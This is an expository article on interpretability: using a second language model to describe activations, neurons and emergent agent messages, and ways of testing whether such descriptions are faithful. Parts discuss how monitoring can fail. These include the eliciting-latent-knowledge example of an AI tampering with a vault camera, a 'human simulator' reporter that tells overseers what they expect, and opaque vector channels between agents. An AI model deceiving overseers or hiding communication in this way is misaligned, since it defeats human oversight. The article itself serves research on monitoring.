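# Using a second model to translate another model's opaque reasoning into plain language

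## What needs translating, and what makes a translation faithful

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, converts the text it receives into long lists of numbers and uses them to produce its reply. People cannot read these numbers, but researchers can give them to a second language model and have it describe them in plain language. The model under study is called the *target model*, and the second model is its translator. Researchers have tried the same approach on single units inside a network, on messages that networks developed to communicate with each other, and on written reasoning that people cannot see or cannot follow.

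Language models write fluently about almost anything, so a translator's description will usually sound right whether or not it is accurate. Readers can't check it against the original reasoning because they can't understand the original. Much of the research on these translators is therefore about how to test their accuracy.

### From tokens to activations

A language model first cuts its input into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the lists and adds them to the lists. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes attention layers, which move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information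 at a single position using units called neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

An *activation* is the list of numbers that a model holds at one layer while it processes one token. Take the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". At the final "is", the model has a new list at every layer, and together these lists must hold whatever it needs to produce "Austin". Any meaning the numbers have came from training, which adjusted the whole network a little at a time until it predicted text well, without anyone choosing what each number should mean.

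Examining the neurons one by one does not explain much either, because most of them are *polysemantic*, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Part of the reason seems to be *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron. A concept such as Texas is then spread across many neurons, each of which also helps represent many other concepts.

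### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

Researchers have other ways of getting at activations, and these now also serve to check what a translator writes.

A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear. To look for Texas, a researcher would collect activations *h* from many prompts, some about Texan places and some not, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive for the Texan ones. If the probe also works on new prompts, the activation contains that information. Probes find only what the researcher thought to look for, and a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information.

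With a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), the researcher does not have to name a concept in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an autoencoder as a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an internal code. The sparse kind incurs a penalty when too many units of the code are active at once. Applied to a language model's activations, it learns a large dictionary of directions, or *features*, and expresses each activation as a combination of a few of them. Many features match recognisable concepts, although the training does not reward this. A person or another model has to name each feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active, and can get the name wrong.

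*Steering* means changing a model's activations and observing how its output changes. The researcher adds a vector *v* to an activation *h*, giving *h + αv*, where *α* sets the strength. The vector is often the difference between activations on two prompts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) took the activations on a prompt that told the model it was being tested and subtracted those on a matched prompt that did not.

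### What a second model may have to translate

A neuron is a permanent part of the network, so a description of one (such as "responds to places in Texas") applies to every text the model might read, and researchers can test it on new text. An activation occurs at one token of one text, so its description applies only to that moment.

Translation poses a different problem when networks invent their own signals, as happens when researchers train several of them together on a task that requires communication. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) traces this set-up to the philosopher David Lewis's signalling game, in which a speaker sees some state of affairs and sends a message, a listener acts on the message, and both earn a reward if the action fits the state. For Lewis, a signal means only what the speaker and listener have come to use it for, so a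 translator has to infer its meaning from their behaviour.

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, so the original is already mostly in words. A second model may still have to summarise those steps because the company keeps them hidden or because they are long and hard to follow. But the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. Šekrst and Geld describe experiments in which researchers cut the chain short or put errors into it, and the answer often stayed the same. A summary can therefore be faithful to the written reasoning and still mislead readers about the computation that produced the answer.

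### Plausible and faithful

The standard vocabulary comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing. Its *faithfulness* is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". A translator's description is faithful if it is true of the target model's state or computation, whether or not it sounds convincing. A *confabulation* is a fluent claim that nothing in the original supports.

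An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. A text generator trained on explanations written by people will learn to write similar ones, but nothing in that training ties its text to the actual reasoning of the model it is explaining. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the program's real grounds.

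People's ratings of descriptions therefore do not measure faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge a description would not need it. A useful description can also be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the explanations that looked better, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on.

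They also doubt that any explanation will be faithful without exception, since simplifying must lose something. They propose judging faithfulness by degree, asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model and type of input. Researchers have not settled how to measure that degree. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, they cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they use various proxies, whose results can vary from one task or model to another.

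### Swapping Texas for California

Suppose a translator offers two descriptions of Haiku's state as it is about to complete the Dallas prompt:

- The model has worked out that Dallas is in Texas and is now retrieving the capital of Texas.
- The model has recognised a familiar sentence about Dallas and is recalling the word that usually ends it.

Both translations are fluent and fit the prompt and the answer, so rereading them can't show which is true. Changing "Texas" to "California" inside the model would help tell them apart. The answer should change to "Sacramento" if Haiku is using the state to find the capital, but stay "Austin" if it is recalling a stock sentence about Dallas.

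For this experiment, Lindsey and colleagues first built a *replacement model* using a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the MLP layers with 30 million features in place of neurons. They then made an *attribution graph*, which maps how features influence one another on a particular prompt, and grouped features with similar meanings under labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". In the graph, the Dallas features activated the Texas features, which, together with the "capital" features, led to "say Austin".

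A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about Haiku, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to identify the features that represented California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, turned the Texas features down and turned the California features up, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

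That is strong evidence for the description that goes through Texas. But the graph also contained a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku uses both paths. A translation that included only the Texas step would describe one real path and miss the other, which is a good reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

The result also holds for other prompts and another model. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same mixture of a Texas step and shortcuts in Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker model from Google. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), Patel, Zhang and Hu gave Gemma 100 questions of this form, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. They had another language model label and group the features, and found a group for the intermediate place on 97 questions.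 Suppressing that group lowered the probability of the right answer and doubling its strength raised it, even on questions that Gemma had got wrong.

Intervention is the best check available, but it is imperfect. Šekrst and Geld point out that the features the researchers swapped belong to the replacement model and might not correspond neatly to anything in Haiku. Haiku itself did produce "Sacramento", though. Intervention is also slow. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that annotating a single graph by hand takes a researcher one to two hours. These limits make a translator that simply writes down what an activation means appealing.

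### Three kinds of claim

Such a translator usually mixes different kinds of claims. For the Dallas prompt, it might write that the text mentions Dallas, that the activation represents Texas, and that the model plans to answer "Austin" and believes the user is testing its geography. Denamganaï distinguishes truths about the input, truths that the activation itself determines, and truths about the whole process, such as what the model plans or intends.

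Only claims about the input can be checked directly. Anyone with the prompt can see whether it mentions Dallas. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of one such translator, acknowledges that invented details about the text are easy to catch, while claims about internal reasoning are harder to verify. Even a correct claim about the input doesn't prove that the translator got it from the activation, because an activation may not preserve every detail of the text. A translator might correctly write that the prompt begins with "Fact" by guessing.

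It is harder to establish whether the activation represents Texas. By Denamganaï's definition, an activation settles a claim only if the claim is true of every computation that could have produced exactly those numbers. Nobody can check all of those computations, so researchers rely on probes, SAEs and interventions, and their evidence may fit several interpretations. Šekrst and Geld imagine an internal state that is active in the same way for Dallas, Houston and El Paso. It might represent Texas, that group of three cities, or large cities in the southern United States. A swap that produces "Sacramento" makes the southern-cities interpretation unlikely, but an internal state that meant "one of these Texan cities" could produce the same result.

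For plans and beliefs, the evidence is even more indirect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether a model believed it was being tested, and acknowledge that they could not observe the belief. They could only change the conditions that ought to strengthen or weaken it and check whether the translator's descriptions changed to match. Šekrst and Geld object that this shows only that some internal state responds to those conditions. That state might track how artificial the prompt looks, in which case "belief" would be the wrong word.

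Unfortunately, these are also the claims that make a translator useful. Denamganaï argues that reading the activation as well as the transcript can improve a monitor's performance only on claims that the transcript leaves open. A translator that is accurate only about the input gives its readers nothing they couldn't get by reading the input.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is difficult to train a translator to be truthful about things that nobody can check. Its example is a SmartVault, a building in which an AI operates the machinery that protects a diamond. A *predictor* takes the view from a camera and a proposed series of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. The system then searches for actions that lead to a video that looks good to people. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others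 tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake.

A predictor that gets the video right even after tampering must in some sense "know" about the tampering, because the camera no longer shows the room. This is its *latent knowledge*. To extract it, Christiano and colleagues consider adding a *reporter*, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct answers only for easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and anyone can see what happened, and hope that the reporter still answers honestly in harder ones.

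Two very different reporters would do equally well on the easy cases. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the direct translator locates the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions and reports what a person would conclude from them. As long as people judge the easy cases correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. If people make mistakes, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces them. When the AI tampers with the camera in a way no person could detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

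Christiano and colleagues look for strategies that work even in the worst case, and reject any strategy for which they can describe a plausible failure. They do not claim that training would produce the human simulator. They find it plausible that direct translation is more natural to learn, since the predictor already represents what is happening in the scene, but they see no guarantee of it. Simple fixes did not provide one. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's internal state, which should penalise a reporter that ignores the state. But a human simulator could still get the reward by using the state as a random seed to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible.

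The Dallas prompt shows the same problem on a small scale. A direct translator would report "Texas" because the activation represents Texas, and a human simulator would report "Texas" because anyone who read the prompt would expect it. After the California swap, the direct translator should report "California", while the simulator should still report "Texas" because it relies on the prompt. Researchers can run this test because they know what they put in, but they don't have that knowledge about a plan or belief the model acquired on its own in training.

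There is now decent evidence that models hold knowledge they fail to express. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites work that found directions in activations that track truth, without using labelled answers, and *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites linear probes that recovered correct answers from models whose output was wrong. Neither finding settles which kind of reporter a given training method will produce. Reporters for language models also exist. They are called *verbalizers*, and they are language models that take an activation as input and write text about it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explicitly links them to the problem of latent knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that verbalizers trained on question-and-answer examples need cases where researchers already have the right answer, just as the SmartVault's reporter does. Their own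 method instead scores a description by how well another model can rebuild the activation from it.

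## Translating messages that agents invented among themselves

Researchers usually use a *referential game*, a form of Lewis's signalling game, to study how networks invent signals. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) describe a simple one in *How agents see things*. Two networks, a Sender and a Receiver, get the same two photographs. The Sender is told which one is the target and picks one symbol from a list of 100. The Receiver gets the photographs in random order, along with the symbol, and guesses which one is the target. Both networks get a reward of 1 if the guess is right.

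At first the symbols mean nothing, so the Receiver picks the right photograph about half the time. Training makes both networks more likely to repeat choices that earned a reward. Over about 1.6 million pairs of photographs, they develop a code in which symbol 37, for example, reliably leads the Receiver to the right photograph.

The signals can also be vectors. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, trained two networks to drive cars across an intersection without colliding. Neither network could see the other's car, but at every step each sent the other a vector of 64 numbers. Nobody could tell from the numbers whether the networks were reporting their exact coordinates or only announcing when they entered and left the intersection. Andreas and colleagues called such messages "neuralese" and tried to build a dictionary matching them with short English phrases.

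### Matching messages by the beliefs they produce

Translation programs usually learn from parallel data, which are texts that exist in both languages. Neuralese has no such data because it has no bilingual speakers. Researchers can still collect English from people who play the same game, and the obvious next step would be to match each vector with the phrase that people use most often in the same situations.

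But two speakers in the same situation may mean different things. In slides for a talk on the paper, Andreas and colleagues show a difficult formula to which one speaker responds "not sure" and another "yes". A translator that matches messages by co-occurrence could therefore translate "not sure" as "yes". In the driving game, a network might send coordinates where a person would type "in the intersection".

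Andreas and colleagues instead count two messages as equivalent if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. Call the speaker's situation *s*, what the listener can see *c*, and the message *z*. A listener who knows how speakers behave can work out the probability of each situation with Bayes' rule:

β(s | z, c) = p(z | s) · p(s, c) / Σ p(z | s′) · p(s′, c)

The sum runs over every situation *s′* the speaker might be in. To compare a vector *z* with a phrase *z′*, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

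D(z, z′, c) = Σ β(s | z, c) · log [β(s | z, c) / β(s | z′, c)]

The final score, *q(z, z′)*, is the average of *D* over the contexts in which speakers would be likely to use both messages. The translation of a vector is the phrase with the lowest score.

Adding up every possible situation would take too long, so the algorithm works from samples:

1. Train one model to predict the network's messages from what it observes, and another to predict people's phrases from what they observe.
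2. Draw a situation for the speaker and a view for the listener.
3. Draw some other situations that the speaker could have been in, given the listener's view.
4. For each candidate phrase, compute the listener's beliefs over these situations after the vector and after the phrase, and take the divergence between them.
5. Repeat, average the results and choose the phrase with the lowest average.

### An example with three colours

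Suppose the speaker has an olive, a brown or a purple chip, each equally likely, and the listener sees nothing that narrows this down. A network sends the vector *v* for 80% of purple chips and for 10% of olive and brown ones. All three chips are dark, and people describe any of them as "dark" 60% of the time and as "brownish" or "purplish" the rest of the time.

| Message | How often speakers use it for olive, brown, purple | Listener's belief in olive, brown, purple | Divergence from *v* | Probability in the situations where the network sends *v* |
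|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v* | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.100, 0.100, 0.800 | 0 | – |
| "dark" | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| "brownish" | 0.35, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.438, 0.438, 0.125 | 1.19 | 0.15 |
| "purplish" | 0.05, 0.05, 0.30 | 0.125, 0.125, 0.750 | 0.007 | 0.25 |

Dividing 0.05, 0.05 and 0.30 by their total of 0.40 gives 0.125, 0.125 and 0.75 as the belief for "purplish". This belief's divergence from *v*, using natural logarithms, is 2 × 0.1 × log(0.1/0.125) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.75), or about 0.007. The probability of "purplish" alongside *v* is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.25.

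Co-occurrence would translate *v* as "dark", because people usually write that when the network sends *v*. Belief matching chooses "purplish", which people write less often but which gives a listener almost the same information as *v*. The divergence for "purplish" would fall to 0.004 if the listener could already rule out brown. Because the divergence depends on the listener's view in this way, the full score averages over such views.

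The method always returns a phrase, even if none of the candidates is a good translation. If people had only written "dark" or "brownish", it would translate *v* as "dark", and the only warning would be the score of 0.46.

### Beliefs or actions

A translator could also aim to make the listener act correctly, whatever the listener ends up believing. Andreas and colleagues describe a game in which the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the size of a shape. One language has a name for every shape, while the other has only the words "few" and "many" for the number of sides. Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives the listener the most accurate belief. "Few" is false of a hexagon and so would be an unfaithful translation, but it would be useful because it is the only word that guarantees the listener pulls the right lever.

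They chose accurate beliefs because they wanted people to understand the networks as well as cooperate with them. They also proved a limit on how much reward this choice can lose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, listeners choose the best action given their beliefs, and no translation has a score above *D*, then the average reward is at most √(2*D*) lower than it would be for a listener who knows the original language. In the colour example, this limit is 0.12 for "purplish" and 0.96 for "dark", which is almost the full range of possible rewards.

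### Colours, birds and cars

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on three games. In the first, the speaker had to identify one of two colours, and in the second, one of two photographs of birds. The English for both came from existing collections of descriptions. For the third, a driving game, they recorded nearly 400 games between paid volunteers, who exchanged more than 2,000 messages.

The main test in *Translating Neuralese* was whether a translated message let a listener pick the speaker's true situation out of two. For translations into English, the listener was a simulated human, which agreed with real people on 83% of the colour questions and 77% of the others. The scores below are the share of correct guesses, and translations chosen at random scored 0.50.

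| Game | Direction | Belief matching | Co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Neuralese to English | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Colours | English to neuralese | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Birds | Neuralese to English | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Birds | English to neuralese | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Driving | Neuralese to English | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Driving | English to neuralese | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Belief matching performed best in every comparison. On colours, the simulated listener did slightly better with translated neuralese than with people's descriptions (0.86 against 0.83), which suggests that the networks had found a more informative way to describe colours and that translation preserved this information. One vector was translated as "magenta, hot, rose" and another as "olive, puke, pea".

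Driving was much harder, with a score of 0.57 that is not far above guessing, while the networks reached 0.85 with untranslated messages. The researchers also replayed recorded human games while a network drove the other car and received translations of the person's messages. Average reward was 1.54 with belief matching, 1.49 with co-occurrence and 1.35 with random translations, compared with 1.93 for two networks that shared a code. Cars completed 67% of games with both belief matching and co-occurrence, so the better translations barely improved the driving.

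These tests were possible because the researchers knew what each speaker could see. They check whether a phrase is true of the speaker's situation, which is the network's input, but not how the network represents that input or what it computes from it. They also work only if people have a phrase for whatever the network is signalling.

### Signals about nothing people would name

People often don't have a word that matches a symbol the agents invented. Bouchacourt and Baroni trained Senders and Receivers on photographs of 463 kinds of object. The two photographs in a pair always showed different kinds, so one would expect a symbol to mean something like "beaver".

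They first looked at which photographs each network represented as similar. The Sender's pattern of similarities matched the Receiver's almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98), but each network's pattern had a correlation of only 0.33 with that of the input vectors, which came from a network trained to recognise objects. Two photographs of avocados that were close together in the input (a similarity of 0.82) ended up far apart in the Sender (−0.27). Photographs of a telephone and a cabin in a field went from a similarity of 0.02 to 0.94.

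The researchers then gave the trained networks pairs of random noise images, which contain no objects. The Receiver still picked the target 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. When the researchers made the other image the target, the Sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of noise pairs, so the choice of symbol seems to depend on a comparison between the two images. A symbol might mean something like "the one with more of this visual property", for a property that people have no word for. An English gloss such as "beaver" could fit many of the games in which the Sender used a symbol and still be false.

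A second version of the game was supposed to prevent this. The Sender might see one beaver and the Receiver another, so the networks could not rely on details of a shared picture. Only 19 of 100 training runs succeeded. The best pair of networks scored 83% on photographs and 87% on noise. Their code must have used something that different photographs of a beaver have in common, so it may have partly reflected objects. But the networks could clearly coordinate without them.

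Belief matching could in principle handle a comparative signal, because it accounts for what the listener sees. But someone would still need to have written a phrase such as "the grainier one" while playing.

### Codes without words

A code that describes recognisable things may still lack parts that correspond to words. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested this with 64 objects that varied in colour, shape and style. An answerer network saw an object, and a questioner network had to report two of the object's attributes, such as colour and shape, after two rounds of questions and answers.

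When both networks had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own codes. Symbol 14 followed by symbol 31 meant a red, filled triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1. A translator could give the meaning of a whole message, but no single symbol meant "red". The networks solved every training example but only 25.6% of examples with objects that were not in the training data, because they had no shared codes for those objects.

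The researchers then cut the vocabularies to three question symbols, one for each attribute, and twelve answer symbols, one for each value. The networks still used the same answer symbol for different things depending on the question and the round, even though the new vocabularies should have made a word-for-word code easy. Accuracy on new objects rose only to 38.5%. The networks learned something like words only after the researchers cut the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. One question symbol then always meant "colour", and the answer "1" to it always meant blue. Accuracy on new objects reached 74.4%.

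Agents using each of the three codes earned perfect scores in training, so a translator has no reason to expect a code to resemble a language just because the agents using it succeed at their task.

### Translating from captions alone

More recent work doesn't need people to play the game. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) trained networks to pick a photograph out of ten using messages of six symbols. They then gave a translator the messages and a separate set of ordinary English photo captions, with no information about which caption belonged with which message.

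Their translator was a language model trained first on English and then on the networks' messages. The researchers then trained it to translate from one language to the other and back, rewarding it for recovering the original. They compared its translations with captions of the photograph the Sender had seen. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap in wording, the translations averaged between 6.1 and 9.2, depending on how the researchers chose the other nine photographs. Translations of messages from untrained networks scored 0.07. The same method scored 5.65 on Chinese captions, though it had fewer of those to learn from.

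So the messages carried information about the photographs, and the translator recovered some of it, though it is less clear how much. On a measure of how well a text fits an image, the best translations scored 0.19, compared with 0.29 for real captions and 0.15 for translations of untrained networks' messages. The best translations were therefore less than a third of the way from the untrained networks' score to that of real captions. The translator also confabulated, ending one otherwise reasonable description with "and a mouse" when the photograph contained none. Levy and colleagues suspect that it was padding the text to the usual length of a caption.

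A deeper problem is that a translator trained on captions will write captions even when the message means something else. When all ten photographs showed the same kind of object, Levy and colleagues suspected that the networks were signalling features such as camera angle, background and object size. Their translator would tend to turn such a signal into a sentence about the object, such as a giraffe, and would score well for it because its output is compared with human captions. They propose a better test for future work, which is to translate a message into English and back and see whether the Receiver can still use it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method of rebuilding an activation from its description can be seen as a referential game of this sort.

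Codes also differ between training runs. Changing only the random starting point produced codes whose translations succeeded and failed on different photographs, so a dictionary for one pair of networks is unlikely to work for another.

Training a translator on the right answers doesn't make translation easy either. UniReps' *Neural Babel* describes a small project in which a speaker network saw five objects, some of them selected by a rule such as "red and circle", and sent a vector of 12 numbers. The listener used the vector to decide which objects the rule selected, and was right 99.6% of the time. A third network, trained on more than a million vectors with the true rules attached, got the whole rule right for only 38% of new vectors, or 43% counting other rules that selected the same objects. Part of the problem was this translator, which chose each word separately and produced a well-formed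 rule only 61% of the time. But even after the researchers subtracted the average vector, two vectors for the same rule had an average similarity of just 0.25, so the vectors probably also carried other information.

### Vectors passed between language models

Language-model agents normally send each other text, but researchers have begun to replace it with vectors, mainly because turning activations into words loses information. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), one model sends its last-layer activations to a second model, and a small trained adapter rescales them so that the second model can read them as if they were tokens. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) compares the two approaches by giving a language model either a chess network's activations or the same network's recommended moves and evaluations in words.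 The language model did better with the activations, and using larger language models did not close the gap.

The drawback is that people can no longer read the messages. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of these systems, calls them "opaque vectors that require auxiliary tooling to interpret". That tooling is still limited. *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (2025) uses an autoencoder to separate what several agents have in common from what is private to one, but separating them does not put them into words. *HyLaT* (2026) finds that messages cluster by subject and that agents attend to each other's vectors, but warns that attention patterns are not causal explanations.

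*LatentRAG* (2026) comes closer to translation. Its model searches for documents using vectors instead of written thoughts and queries, and is also trained to reconstruct that text from the vectors. If it succeeds, the vectors contain enough information to produce the text, but the search could still depend on other information in them.

Other researchers test what a message does without translating it. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) swap the message for one that the same sender produced for a different problem. In one experiment, vector messages raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems by 15 percentage points, and messages from the wrong problem still raised it by 8.3 points. Less than half of the benefit was specific to the problem, so even a perfect translation of the message's content would have explained only part of why it helped.

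The content can matter a great deal, though. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) trained a channel of four vectors between two models that write by repeatedly revising a whole text. They gave each model one of the two facts needed to answer a science question. The receiver answered 72.6% of questions correctly without messages, 80.8% with the correct messages and 46.8% with messages from other questions. In a simpler task, one model knew which of ten slots to look up and the other had the table of codes. When the researchers changed the code in the table, the first model's answer changed to the new code every time.

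Gazzaev and colleagues point out that they could establish this without translating the vectors into sentences, and they do not claim that the models developed a language people could read. Their swap would also be a good test for a translator, which should report the new code whenever the receiver acts on it.

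## GPT-4 describing the neurons of GPT-2

Researchers who study a neuron have an advantage over those who translate messages between agents, because they can run any text through the model and record exactly how active the neuron is at each token. But models have many neurons. GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 MLP neurons, with 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe every one and then test the descriptions.

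### Explain, simulate, score

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, set out the procedure for a single neuron:

1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 and record the neuron's activity at every token.
2. Take the five excerpts with the highest peaks, write each token next to its activity, and ask GPT-4 for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
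3. Give GPT-4 the description and new excerpts without the activity values, and have it predict the activity at every token. In this step, GPT-4 acts as the *simulator*.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activity. This is the description's score.

Like the listener in a referential game, the simulator has only the description to go on. A description therefore scores well if it carries information about the neuron, regardless of how convincing or clumsy it sounds.

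If *a* is the real activity at a token, *s* is the simulated activity, and *ā* and *s̄* are their averages over all the tokens in the test, then:

score = Σ (a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ (a − ā)² · Σ (s − s̄)²]

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activity, and a score of 0 means they do not track it. Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a few random excerpts might contain no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore tested each description on five excerpts with very high activity and five random ones.

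Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their university class notes, *Automated Interpretability*. While GPT-2 runs, the researcher replaces the neuron's real activity with the simulator's predictions and measures how much GPT-2's next-token probabilities change. The researcher then does the same with the neuron's average activity. The score is 1 minus the first change divided by the second, so it is 1 if substituting the predictions makes no difference and 0 if they do no better than the average. Because this test took a lot of compute, Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation between predicted and real activity, which they found to be a reasonable stand-in.

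GPT-4 both wrote and read the descriptions, so a description could in principle have worked as a private code, with wording whose effect on the simulator didn't match its ordinary meaning. The researchers checked that people also preferred the higher-scoring descriptions.

### A neuron for Texan cities

Suppose a neuron responds strongly to cities in Texas and weakly to days of the week. The test uses two excerpts, "flew from Dallas to Houston" and "lunch in Boston on Monday". The activations, on a scale from 0 to 10, are invented.

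| | flew | from | Dallas | to | Houston | lunch | in | Boston | on | Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Simulated from "places in Texas" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated from "names of cities" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The real activity and the predictions from "places in Texas" both average 2. Putting the deviations from these averages into the formula gives 120 / √(112 × 160), or about 0.90. "Names of cities" gets 100 / √(112 × 210), or about 0.65, because it wrongly predicts activity on "Boston".

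"Places in Texas" scores 0.90 even though it leaves out days of the week. The score also depends heavily on which excerpts are in the test. If the second excerpt had been "lunch in town on Monday", "names of cities" would also have scored 0.90, because the two descriptions would have led to the same predictions.

### Mostly low scores

The vast majority of GPT-4's descriptions scored poorly, according to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a summary published alongside the paper of the same name. It reports more than 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, meaning that, according to GPT-4, the description accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activity. *exploring llama 3 8b mlp neurons* counts 5,203 neurons with scores above 0.7, or 1.7% of the total. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, finds an average score of 0.160 in a sample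 of 400 neurons.

The neurons with the best scores were mostly in the early layers, and OpenAI's researchers did not find most of them very interesting. Scores fell in deeper layers and fell sharply in larger models, which was discouraging because the researchers hoped to use the method on their largest models. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, and the simulator also fell short of human performance. Scores improved somewhat when the researchers used stronger explainer models, or when they had GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples and revise its description after seeing how active the neuron was on them.

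Far stronger models now write such descriptions, so the 2023 scores are mainly of historical interest. But some of the limits that OpenAI listed would apply to any explainer. A short description cannot cover a polysemantic neuron, which responds to many unrelated things, and a neuron may represent something people have no word for, as the symbols in Bouchacourt and Baroni's game seemed to. The descriptions also cover only the text that activates a neuron and leave out the effects of its activity. A neuron that is active on full stops might make the next word start with a capital letter or help count sentences, and "full stops" would describe it equally well in either case. And because a description records only a correlation, it could fail on unusual text.

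Lee and colleagues found that descriptions experts rate highly can still give a model little help in predicting a neuron's activity. Five of the researchers rated GPT-4's descriptions while looking at the neurons' activity, using neurons that already had fairly good published scores. With the original prompt, the average rating was 4.4 out of 5. When a model simulated neurons chosen in the same way, the average correlation between simulated and real activity was only 0.23. The simulator was GPT-3.5, which probably explains part of the gap.

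### Testing the most confident descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues counted about 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. They tested whether the descriptions were faithful for a random sample of 300 of these neurons.

Their *observational test* checks whether a neuron is active on everything that fits its description and on nothing else. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each description, and the researchers put them into sentences to see whether they activated the neuron. They checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid. They also searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those tokens fitted the description.

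On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the examples that fitted their descriptions (the *precision*), and the descriptions covered 50% of the examples on which the neurons were active (the *recall*). A neuron that GPT-4 had described as responding to days of the week was inactive on "Thursday". Another, described as responding to four-digit years, was active on "1959" but not on "2003". Still, the descriptions averaged 0.56 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while descriptions assigned to random neurons got 0.

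Within the sample, neurons with higher GPT-4 scores did not do better on this test (the correlation was −0.1). All the scores were between 0.8 and 1, which made a strong relationship unlikely, but a score of 0.95 instead of 0.85 was still not a reason to trust a description more.

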